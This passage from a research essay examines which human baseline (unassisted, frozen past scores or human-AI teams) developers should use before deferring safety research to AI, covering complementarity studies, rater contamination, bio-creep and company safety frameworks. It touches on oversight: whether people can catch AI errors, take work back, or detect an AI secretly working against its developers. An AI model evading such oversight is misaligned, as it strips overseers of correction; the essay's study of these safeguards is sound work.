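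A follow-up post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, estimates that testing each new model would cost roughly $10,000, for 50 tasks that each take a person with AI an hour. Using experts in a field such as AI research could cost ten times as much, and research tasks lasting days would cost even more.

The follow-up also points out two problems with choosing tasks. People stop doing some tasks once a model can handle them, as happened with simple web page components, so a fixed set of tasks goes out of date. And companies train new models on tasks that are valuable and easy to check, which are also the easiest tasks to put in a study. The measured improvement may therefore be larger than the improvement in people's actual work.

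Recruitment could also be a problem, because some participants would have to use the older model and OpenAI's poll suggests that few researchers would want to. It would probably be a milder problem than the one METR had. A laboratory could instead test people with each model when it is new, but by the second test they would also have had more practice at working with AI.

### Uplift and synergy

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define two ratios for comparing a team with its parts. They wrote their framework to measure how much AI helps people cause harm, for example by planning a biological attack, but the arithmetic works equally well for research:

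uplift ratio = team score ÷ human score without AI

synergy ratio = team score ÷ the better of the human score without AI and the AI's score alone

The framework therefore requires three groups: people alone (with ordinary tools such as web search), AI alone, and people with AI. Without the AI-alone group, we couldn't tell whether a team scored well only because the person passed on the model's answer.

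*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from a judgement task in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The uplift ratio is 69 ÷ 55, or about 1.25, so people were about a quarter more accurate with the AI than without it. The synergy ratio is 69 ÷ 73, or about 0.95, so people with the AI were still less accurate than the AI alone.

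For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone but 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 of the results came with a score for AI alone, so most could show whether the team beat people alone (uplift) but not whether it beat both people alone and AI alone (synergy). The averages also cover very different tasks, and people checked only small samples of the agents' work.

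Both ratios use the human score without AI, so both still need an unassisted baseline, but the uplift ratio can be more sensitive to changes in it. If skill erosion lowered the unassisted score in the example from 55% to 50%, the uplift ratio would rise to 1.38, although neither the AI nor the team had improved. The synergy ratio would stay at 0.95, as it would for any unassisted score below 73%. A rough human score is therefore enough to calculate synergy when AI is clearly ahead of unassisted people, but the score needs to be accurate when people may still be ahead, as on *TASTE*.

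The uplift ratio also fails when people can't do a task at all without AI, because it then divides by zero. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has given someone a new dangerous capability. In research, it could just mean that nobody tried the task without AI, which may be true of some tasks that Atria Dawn participants called infeasible without it.

### When a combination beats both parts

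Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a human-AI combination that did beat both the AI alone and people without it. The task was to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. An AI checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. Groups of people recruited online, voting on each sentence without the checker, were right 80.6% of the time.

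The AI checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and Jain and colleagues used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, they used the people's answer instead. On the 280 sentences where this happened, the people scored 71.3% and the checker 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

They then tested one unassisted condition and nine kinds of assistance on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Some participants saw only the AI's search results, while others also saw selected quotations, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. In one condition, two AI arguments took opposite sides. Only search results with quotations, shown without reasoning or a verdict, clearly helped. They raised the average person's accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. With nine comparisons, one such result could more easily arise by chance, but there is a plausible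 reason for it. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, whereas the quotations helped when it was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

In a later round, people with this kind of help brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Part of that gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a final round, the individual accuracy of unassisted people had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining their votes with the AI's gave 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone.

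On a wider range of questions, combining people with AI barely improved on the AI alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered expert-level science questions, long documents, fact-finding and the detection of deception. On the 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, people scored 49.9%, and the best method of choosing between their answers scored 69.3%. That is a gain of about four questions over the AI alone, and the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect so small.

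The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, which limited how much any combination of the two could improve on the AI alone. The AI's confidence also did little to identify those questions. On deception, the part of the test closest to safety work, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the AI alone scored 37.7%. The uplift ratio is therefore 1.35 and the synergy ratio 1.02, but the lead over the AI is less than one question out of 122. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but their improvement on the others was not statistically significant, so they seem mostly to have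 adopted the AI's correct answers rather than corrected its mistakes.

Splitting a question into smaller parts, and giving people the parts the AI was unsure about, helped with fact-finding and long documents but not with detecting deception. When a suspicious conversation was about gardening, for example, the AI produced subtasks about gardening, and nobody was asked to decide whether the AI in the conversation was deceiving its user.

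### People who repeat the AI's mistakes

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), used tasks chosen for their relevance to AI safety. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the study used their most common answer.

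Unassisted people scored 62.5% and the AI, a Claude Sonnet model, scored 65.3%. They often got different questions wrong. Someone who always knew which of them to trust would have scored 78.0%, so combining their answers well could have raised the score a lot.

None of the methods achieved much of this gain. In one method, people chose with the help of three candidate answers from Sonnet. In another, Gemini divided the question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to people. Shi and colleagues also tested rules for choosing between the human and AI answers in 260 set-ups. Even when they picked the best rule for each set-up afterwards, the chosen answers scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

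More worryingly, AI help made people worse at spotting the mistakes that a supervisor is there to catch, which the overall scores don't show. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unassisted people were right 36.7% of the time, but people who saw its candidate answers were right 20.6% of the time. Gemini's help produced a similar fall. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy dropped from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

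Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't establish that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Nobody knows whether people in the unassisted group got outside help, either. One dataset's instructions prohibited it, but the others that Shi and colleagues inspected didn't say whether people could search the web.

| Combination | People alone | AI alone | Combined | Uplift ratio | Synergy ratio |
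|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: AI decides, or people with quotations if it is unsure | 80.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| Xu and colleagues: AI or people, depending on confidence | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 1.39 | 1.01 |
| Shi and colleagues: people with Sonnet's candidate answers | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Shi and colleagues: people with Gemini's subtasks | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% | 1.03 | 1.02 |

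Gemini's own score in the last row follows from other figures in the paper, and the one-point lead over it may be noise.

The clearest success came from dividing the work. Jain and colleagues used people's answers only for the 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure, and the AI's verdicts for the other 1,638. *AutoAnalysis* also found more synergy in studies where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those studies may have differed in other ways.

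Combining human and AI answers helps only if the human and the AI make different mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) tested this with image labelling. Combining answers improved accuracy by 4.2% on average when the correlation between human and AI errors was below a calculated threshold, but had no detectable benefit when it was above. The team also needs a person or rule that can tell whose answer to trust on a given question, which was missing in the two broader studies.

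The results also depend on the choice of tasks. *CentaurEval* (2025) used coding tasks designed so that AI alone would almost always fail. Software engineers without AI passed 20% of the tasks, AI alone passed none, and the best combination passed 30%, a synergy ratio of 1.5. Shi and colleagues likewise looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and dropped a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%. Such tasks are suitable for studying how people and AI complement each other. But a developer would probably consider deference first on tasks where AI scores 95%, and these experiments provide little evidence of what a person adds there.

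### How old data reversed a result

Shi and colleagues also describe a mistake that anyone who maintains human baselines over several years could easily make. Some of their ratings predated their rating platform and had no label to show whether people had received AI help. The software counted unlabelled ratings as unassisted.

As a result, the unassisted group had an average of 7.26 answers per question on one fact-finding dataset, while the assisted groups had about 3.15. Bigger groups usually vote more accurately. If each person has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they answer independently, a majority vote of three people is right about 65% of the time and a majority vote of seven about 71%. The extra voters made working without AI look better than working with it, but the apparent effect of assistance reversed once Shi and colleagues removed the old ratings.

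A second error made assistance look more helpful than it was. One dataset asked for four true-or-false answers, and the software rejected answers in an unexpected format. It discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings but only 0.08% of those from people using Gemini's subtasks, because the assisted interface controlled how people typed their answers. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on that dataset.

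In both cases the raw answers were fine, and the error came from how they were handled. A laboratory that kept only the final percentages could not have found either mistake. To find them, it would need to keep each person's answer, what AI help that person had, and how many people had answered the same question.

### Benchmarks that already use assisted people

Some benchmarks already treat people with AI as the human reference, though not always clearly. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office work that requires finding and combining information from many files. They gave 20 experts a set of 100 tasks and let them use agents as tools. The experts met 80.7% of the scoring criteria, compared with about 60% for the best agent working alone.

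Tang and colleagues call the 80.7% a "human+tool result" in one place, but the "human baseline" and the "human expert level" elsewhere. They attribute it to the experts' ability to plan and to see how files relate to each other. The experiment can't support that explanation, because no experts worked without agents. People with agents did better than agents alone, which is evidence that the people contributed something, but we don't know how much of the 80.7% they could have achieved without agents. Another laboratory would also struggle to reproduce this uplifted baseline, because the account of the experiment doesn't name the agents the experts used.

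In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), an AI has to build another AI agent for a business, such as one that checks invoices or answers bank customers' questions. For the human baseline, two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. Srivastava and colleagues introduce this baseline by noting that "non-AI baselines are rare", but theirs also allowed people to use AI.

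The participants worked with Opus 4.8 and were compared with the same model working alone. The participants' average score was higher on four tasks, and the model's was higher on three. The participants did much better at the invoice task (0.99 against 0.72), while the model alone did better at making slides (0.70 against 0.54). With two people per task, either result could depend on who took part.

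The people in the study also seem to have helped by finding out what the customer wanted. Each task began with a vague request from a simulated customer, who gave details only when asked. The participants obtained 83% of the relevant requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 alone. This difference may be more useful for safety research than the final scores, because safety problems are often vague when first stated too.

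### Problems with using a team as the reference

A team's score depends on the model, the interface and how well people know both. Jain and colleagues found that results with the same AI checker changed depending on which parts of its output people saw and how much practice they had. In *AppSci-Bench*, the software around the model also made a large difference. With similar instructions to test and improve its work, Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7% in the study's own agent software and 59.1% in Claude Code. The human participants used Claude Code but were compared with Opus 4.8 running in the study's software, so part of their lead on some tasks may have come from better software.

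An unassisted score depends on the test conditions, as *TASTE* showed, but a human-AI team's score depends on more conditions, and they change faster. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the test with it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ai centaur benchmarks* proposes stating the resources used, including the minutes of human time and the amount of computing. This would distinguish a team in which someone worked for four hours from one in which someone only approved the AI's work. A good report would also give the model's version, the interface, and participants' experience with both.

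A second problem is that if the team uses the model under test, the model is partly compared with itself. Suppose people accept the AI's answer on 80% of questions and use their own judgement on the rest, where they are 15 points more accurate than the AI. The team's overall lead is then 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. A rule that allowed people to defer to the AI when it scored within five points of the team would be satisfied, even though the AI was 15 points behind on the questions people answered themselves. If people deferred more the following year, the gap would shrink further without any improvement in the AI.

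This is worse for fuzzy tasks, where human opinions often serve as the answer key. If the raters for a test like *TASTE* asked a model which proposal was better, its opinion could end up in the key, and the model would earn points for agreeing with itself. Giving the raters a different company's model would only partly help. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people and a model.

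The comparison also becomes less informative once the AI alone matches the team. People may have stopped contributing, or they may be correcting some of the AI's mistakes while introducing as many new ones. If they fix 12 errors in 100 questions and introduce 12 others, the team's score equals the AI's. Removing the people would leave the score unchanged but bring back the 12 errors they had fixed, which might be the serious ones. To tell these cases apart, a laboratory has to compare answers question by question, including answers that people gave before they saw the AI's.

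According to the rough chronology in *Cyborg evals*, the best chess programs and the best human players were close to equal in 1997, and programs were ahead by 2005. From 2005 to 2007, people working with programs still beat programs alone. Whether they had any advantage between 2010 and 2017 is disputed, and they have had none since 2017, the year of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Human help therefore continued to improve programs' play for at least two years, and perhaps twelve, after programs had overtaken people.

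In chess, a human-AI team's loss to a program playing alone was enough to show that the human partner no longer helped, because the result of a game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Programs can also keep improving by playing each other, without a human reference. A developer whose model has matched a human-AI team at choosing research directions has no equivalent contest to use.

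## How the choice of baseline moves the threshold for deference

A developer deciding whether to defer to an AI might compare its score with that of people working without AI today, people tested a few years ago, or people working with AI. The same AI can pass against one of these baselines and fail against another, and the main proposals for handing over safety research do not specify which one to use.

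### What the proposals ask for

Redwood Research suggests aiming for AIs whose research ability, wisdom and judgement are "competitive with top human experts" in safety research. It admits that nobody really knows what level would be enough, and thinks a lower one might do if the first AIs can improve their successors. The decision to defer depends on an *indifference point*, where the developer's best guess is that deferring is as good as the alternatives. This point depends on how much time the developer has, so a company with almost no time left might reasonably defer to an AI that will probably fail, while one with years to spare should demand a lot from an AI first.

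The philosopher Carlsmith sets a similar bar in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* His "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) is AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People could still supervise such an AI, so reaching the bar doesn't mean handing the research over to it. Carlsmith also notes that experts disagree about which alignment research is good, so it is unclear who decides what counts as top-expert level.

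In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, Clymer (2025) imagines a group of AI advisers doing the equivalent of many months of human research and debate on a question such as whether to release a model. He proposes that the developer should defer to their advice if it is better than the conclusions people would otherwise reach, even if it is imperfect.

None of these standards includes a score or specifies how much AI help the human experts would have, and their wording suggests different baselines. Carlsmith says that an alignment MVP would do at least as well as "only human labor", which suggests an unassisted baseline. Clymer's "otherwise" suggests a comparison with what people would actually do, and most of them would now use AI. Redwood Research expects people to use huge amounts of supervised AI labour before they defer, so its indifference point also implies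 a comparison with people who have AI, but its target of "top human experts" doesn't mention AI help.

A developer can benefit from AI long before it meets any of these standards. One commenter on Clymer's post guessed that AIs able to do week-long machine-learning tasks, but without interesting ideas of their own, could make safety work 5 to 10 times faster. The commenter also argued that AI has to be fully competitive with people only when people defer to it.

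### One AI, three answers

Suppose a test consists of 100 research decisions with known right answers. Researchers without AI scored 60 in 2024 and score 50 now, while researchers working with AI score 75. If the developer defers to any AI that scores at least as high as the human baseline, the threshold for deference could be 50, 60 or 75, depending on which baseline it chooses.

| Human baseline | Score | AI scoring 55 | AI scoring 65 | AI scoring 78 |
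|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, today | 50 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Unassisted, frozen in 2024 | 60 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Team, today | 75 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The AI scoring 55 passes only because people have become worse at working alone, which lowers the threshold. AI help raises the threshold, so the AI scoring 65 beats both unassisted baselines but fails against the AI-assisted team.

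The range of scores where the choice of baseline decides the outcome can also grow. Here it runs from 50 to 75. If teams had scored 65 in 2024, it would have run only from 60 to 65 then. If erosion and AI help both continue, more AIs will land in this range.

With a lenient baseline, a developer could replace the team with the AI scoring 55 and truthfully report that the AI is better than unassisted people. But over 1,000 similar decisions, the AI would make 450 mistakes, while the team would make 250.

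But these scores leave out how much work people can get through. Suppose the team has time for only 400 of the 1,000 decisions, and the other 600 go to a default option that is right half the time. The team gets 300 right and the default gets 300 right, for a total of 600. Giving all 1,000 to the AI scoring 55 would lower the total to 550. If the team kept its 400 and the AI took the other 600, the total would rise to 300 + 330 = 630.

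So it can make sense to defer to an AI that falls short of both the team and the 2024 baseline, if it does only work nobody would otherwise do. This follows the logic of an indifference point, which compares each of the AI's decisions with what would happen without it. This reasoning assumes that the AI's mistakes are no more harmful than those that would occur without it, which a developer would have to check.

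### A baseline with AI for part of the work

Real studies don't always fit into one row of the table. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI plans experiments and recruited 24 experts for eight AI research tasks. The experts had to choose and design experiments and interpret the results without AI, but Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The models under test had the same AI coder and the same limits, which were 40 hours of use on one graphics processor and 120 hours overall.

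This is an uplifted baseline, but the AI mostly helps with coding. Since the AI writes the code, a decline in people's coding skills should barely affect their scores. A decline in their ability to plan experiments would still lower the baseline and make it easier for an AI to pass.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing a model and the experts need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert baseline's processor hours ÷ model's processor hours

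If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the experts 40, its multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At least two experts attempted each task and the best attempt served as the baseline, so Opus 5.5 met a stricter standard than the average expert's performance.

The model might not have passed if the experts had also used AI for planning. If AI had made them *k* times as efficient, the model's multiplier would have fallen to roughly 2.3 ÷ *k*. At the low end of the confidence interval, a 15% gain in efficiency would have erased the model's lead.

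How long a stricter baseline would delay deference depends on how fast AI is improving. The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, catching up with a baseline *k* times as demanding takes

delay in months = 3 × log₂(*k*)

which is three months if *k* is 2 and six months if *k* is 4. Progress is slower on the quality of the final result, regardless of how much computing a model used. Models' scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, so catching up with a baseline twice as high would take more than a year. The delay could be longer still if people in the team always had the newest model, because the baseline would rise with each release.

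Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check. On fuzzier tasks, the delay could be indefinite. In Wang's rerun of *TASTE*, newer models did no better than older ones at predicting which proposals researchers prefer. The choice of baseline therefore probably matters most for research judgement, where human scores are also hardest to interpret.

### How small losses add up

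Once a developer has accepted an AI for some task, it may stop testing people and compare each new model with the previous one. Suppose a model can pass while scoring up to 3 points below whatever it is compared with, to allow for noise. If people scored 60, the first AI could pass with 57, and later models with 54, 51, 48 and 45. The fifth model could therefore be 15 points worse than the people it replaced. A developer might accept a worse model because it writes better code or costs less.

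Medical researchers call this kind of decline *bio-creep*. They worry about it in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one. Beryl and Vach (2011) explain in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* that a slightly inferior treatment can become the comparison for the next generation of trials, so treatments can get worse over time.

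A clinical trial often can't include a placebo group, because it would be wrong to withhold a treatment that works. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) describes how researchers then use older data to estimate how much better the existing treatment is than a placebo. A laboratory that can't recruit people for a group that works without AI is in a similar position, though this is only an analogy.

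One remedy is to keep the original comparison. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, recommends basing the permitted loss at least partly on the existing drug's original placebo-controlled trials. For AI, this would mean comparing every model with the original human score. With that score fixed at 60 and a permitted loss of 3 points, the model scoring 54 would fail.

This works only if the old score is still relevant. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* (Julious, 2011) lists the assumption that the existing treatment is as effective in the new trial as it was in the old one. Using a 2024 human score today similarly assumes that the same people would have done equally well on today's problems.

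The threshold also depends on how much worse than the baseline the AI is allowed to be. Drug regulators typically aim to preserve at least half of the existing treatment's effect, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study whose title states its conclusion. On *TASTE*, guessing scores 50% and the human baseline is 77%, so preserving half of the human lead over guessing would put the threshold at 63.5%. If each later model had to preserve only half of the previous model's lead, the third could pass with about 53%.

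In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon studied a closer parallel to AI deference, in which a company keeps updating medical software that uses machine learning. They count an update as acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and at most slightly worse on the others. Five AI models in a row could each meet this standard by coding better than the one before while judging research 3 points worse.

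In simulations, bio-creep regularly occurred under simple approval rules, such as comparing each update with the current version or with the first approved one. Comparing only with the current version lets small losses accumulate over successive updates. Comparing only with the first version prevents this, but an update can still undo improvements made since then.

Repeated testing is a problem under either rule. If a test wrongly passes a bad model 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 bad models will pass. Feng and colleagues contained the decline with rules that compare updates with all earlier approved versions and limit errors across the whole series of tests. These rules still approved most of the beneficial updates. But the simulations assumed that patients and data stayed the same, whereas safety research keeps changing.

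An imprecise test also makes it easier for a worse model to pass. A trial meant to show that a drug is better will usually fail if it can't detect differences, but in a non-inferiority trial, finding no difference can count as success, as *Through the looking glass* explains. Suppose two models take a test the size of *TASTE*, with 92 questions, and make independent errors. If the old model is right 60% of the time and the new one 54%, the new one will score no more than 3 points below the old one about a third of the time.

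Testing a 3-point limit properly takes far more than 92 questions. If two models are equally good and each answers about 60% of questions correctly, a developer would need about 4,200 questions to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual level of confidence, that the new model is less than 3 points worse. Giving both models the same questions could reduce that number, but almost certainly not to 92.

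### When raters copy the AI

If raters consult an AI, its preferences can end up in the answer key. Baig and colleagues found that researchers scored 77% on *TASTE* and the best AI scored 60%, which gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose each rater independently copied that AI's preference on 30% of the pairs and judged the rest alone.

The AI would always agree with a rater who had copied it, and would agree with the others 60% of the time as before:

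AI's agreement with raters = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%

Two raters would both copy the AI on 9% of pairs, where they would always agree. On 42% of pairs exactly one would copy it, and they would agree 60% of the time. On the other 49% both would judge alone and agree 77% of the time:

raters' agreement with each other = 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.6 + 0.49 × 0.77 ≈ 72%

The 17-point gap disappears, although neither the AI nor the researchers have become better or worse at judging proposals. Other rates of copying give the following results.

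| Share of pairs copied | AI's agreement with raters | Raters' agreement with each other | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 77% | 17 points |
| 10% | 64% | 74% | 10 points |
| 20% | 68% | 72% | 4 points |
| 30% | 72% | 72% | None |
| 50% | 80% | 74% | −6 points |

The human score changes much less than the AI's. It falls a little when some raters copy and others don't, then rises again as copying becomes common. A laboratory that watched only the human baseline could easily miss the contamination. If we use the 83% agreement found on pairs where the same people scored both proposals, it would take more copying to close the gap, but it would still close once raters copied about 37% of pairs.

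We don't know whether the *TASTE* raters consulted AI, and real copying wouldn't be random. People would probably copy most often when they were unsure, and Baig and colleagues kept only answers that raters were strongly confident about. That filter could remove much of the contamination, unless seeing the AI agree with them made raters more confident. Copying also doesn't change the answer on pairs where the rater would have agreed with the AI anyway.

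Drug trials have a similar problem when patients switch to the other group's treatment, which makes the two groups more alike, just as copying makes raters and the AI more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly declaring a worse treatment non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

Replacing raters' opinions with researchers' later choices wouldn't fully solve this. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well AI agents predict the papers that a research community publishes after a cutoff date. It treats those papers as a record of what people chose to pursue, without assuming that they chose well. If researchers increasingly use AI to pick their projects, AI may become better at predicting their choices without becoming better at research.

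In a blinded study in *IdeaTaste*, experts judged AI proposals that matched no later human work and human papers that the AI hadn't anticipated. They rated the AI proposals as less feasible and less likely to succeed, which makes it less likely that the AI had good ideas that people ignored.

### Deciding to hand over and being able to take back

The right baseline depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer deciding whether to hand over work now would naturally compare the AI with the people and tools that do the work today. If researchers already use AI, handing over the work replaces a team of humans and AI, so the baseline is that team's score. This fits both Clymer's test and Redwood Research's indifference point.

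The case for the team baseline has two limits. As in the example with 1,000 decisions, an AI can score below the team and still be useful for work the team has no time to do. And if the team uses the AI under test, the comparison is partly between the AI and itself. Both are reasons to look at the team's score task by task, but neither makes today's unassisted score a better guide to what would change if the work were handed over to the AI.

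One argument for automation does need an unassisted baseline, from before researchers came to depend on AI. Carlsmith reasons that if people could work out how to build safe superintelligence by themselves, they could also do it with AIs that match top human experts. Suppose researchers with the skills of 2024 could have succeeded, but today's researchers could no longer do it without AI. An AI that only matched today's unassisted researchers might then fail too. In the invented case, Carlsmith's argument would require a score of 60, not 50.

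A developer also needs to know whether people could notice the AI's mistakes or take the work back. Redwood Research expects the AIs to keep assessing how deference is going, and to bring humans back if that looks better than the alternatives. Carlsmith describes automated research that continues while people review it and step in when they find a problem. Both arrangements depend on what people can do when they don't trust the AI. You can't tell this from a team score of 75, because the people in the team might score 50 or 70 alone.

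If people took work back because a model turned out to be faulty, they might still use an older model or one from another company. That would help less if the models shared the fault, or if people couldn't tell which ones had it. The best baseline for this question is therefore how well people do with only the tools they would still trust, with their unassisted score as a cautious lower limit.

Doing a task and noticing someone else's mistakes are also different skills. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, unassisted people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than overall. To find out whether people could catch the AI's errors, a developer should have them look for real or planted mistakes.

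If unassisted researchers' score falls from 60 to 50, an AI compared with them is more likely to pass. But people would also be less able to correct the AI or replace it, which is a reason for more caution. A rule based only on today's unassisted score would therefore lower the threshold for deference as deference became harder to reverse.

The developer could avoid this by setting two separate conditions: the AI must match the team, and people working without AI must stay above a fixed minimum score. In the invented case, an AI scoring 78 meets the first condition, but if the minimum were 55, people scoring 50 would fail the second. The developer could still defer to the AI on decisions that are easy to reverse, and keep people in charge of the rest until their scores recovered.

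How much weight the second condition deserves depends on how much time developers have. Redwood Research argues that if AIs are better than people at keeping deference safe in the time available, and nobody can slow down, letting the AIs repair a problem would be better than halting. People's ability to take over would then be of little use, however well they scored on a test, but with months to spare it could prevent a disaster. Developers can't be sure in advance which situation they will face, so it seems unwise to let that ability disappear.

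### Where human judgement is flawed

All of these baselines assume that human performance is worth matching. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people's judgement is systematically wrong on some of the most important safety tasks. They give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely believed, despite a lack of evidence, that an invisible medium called the aether carried light waves. An AI that matched those physicists would have shared their belief.

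Physicists corrected their mistake because experiments eventually exposed it. Safety researchers may not have time to correct theirs, since a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful AI is safe could release it before anyone finds the error. Better recruitment or stricter rules on AI use would make the human score more accurate, but they wouldn't make human judgement good enough.

Redwood Research considers the objection that safety researchers disagree so much that their judgement must be unreliable, and replies that the same problem would exist if people did all the work. Clymer similarly argues that if AI agents are about as earnest as the researchers they replace, the situation is no worse than before. These arguments are reasonable when the choice is between people and AI. But they don't show that the risk would be acceptable with either, and a developer may also be able to stop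 or slow down.

Carlsmith points out that we often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research. Such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, which is another reason to set the threshold above parity.

Copies of one AI tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them may remove few errors. Suppose three human reviewers each make the wrong decision 10% of the time, independently of each other. Their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If three copies of an AI are also wrong 10% of the time but always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is still wrong 10% of the time. The AI is then as accurate as a single reviewer but makes more than three times as many mistakes as the panel.

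To match the panel, this AI would need to be right 97.2% of the time instead of 90%. Real reviewers share some biases, so the difference would usually be smaller. But if several people would normally check a decision, the developer should compare the AI with the whole group's result.

An AI could match experts on each piece of research and still be far too confident about what the research shows as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI isn't secretly working against its developers. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if they all rely on the same untested theory of how AI behaves. A developer would therefore need to compare the AI with people on the overall conclusion as well as on each paper.

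## Ways to keep a human reference over time

A developer who wants an unassisted baseline in 2028 can reuse one from an earlier year or collect a new one. Earlier scores go out of date, and new ones come from people whose skills may have changed. Companies and researchers have tried or proposed several ways to address these problems.

### Frozen baselines in company safety frameworks

AI companies already use frozen baselines to decide when a model needs more safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for capabilities that could cause severe harm, and three of these thresholds refer to a past year.

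| Threshold | What a model must do to reach it | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Help a novice make a known threat, beyond what unlimited use of 2021's tools would allow | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| AI self-improvement, High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to their "2024 baseline" | Security controls |
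| AI self-improvement, Critical | Outperform human research scientists, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

A model that reaches one of these thresholds gets more restrictions. None of them permits OpenAI to defer to it.

This version dates from April 2025 and may soon be replaced. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. It was still applying the framework in September, when it released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

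OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and European law, keeps the 2021 tools as the comparison for biology. For loss of control, however, it compares models with "expert" humans without specifying a year or set of tools. If those experts may use AI, the threshold rises whenever AI improves, and a model will reach it later.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also used a frozen baseline, the average pace of AI progress from early 2018 to early 2024. They set a threshold at twice that pace, or two years of such progress in one year. OpenAI's threshold was a fivefold acceleration.

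A human reference can also be designed to change over time. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people, with limits that could change as human capabilities grow, but they give no number. If "human capabilities" includes what people can do with AI, each new model could raise the limit for the next one.

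### Can anyone measure against 2021 or 2024?

The 2021 baseline is easier to reproduce because it consists of tools. A laboratory could give participants papers, textbooks and software from 2021 and block everything newer. The result would be approximate because nobody can still use the search engines of 2021, and participants would remember what they had learned since then.

The framework's 2024 baseline is a group of people, and the framework includes no measurement of what they could do. Many researchers were already using chatbots and code completion in 2024, so the baseline isn't unassisted. It's also unclear how the baseline applies to someone who joined OpenAI in 2026.

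OpenAI's poll comparing its newest model with help from a mid-career engineer comes close to testing the High threshold for self-improvement. But respondents stated a preference, which doesn't measure output, and they had to imagine the engineer's help.

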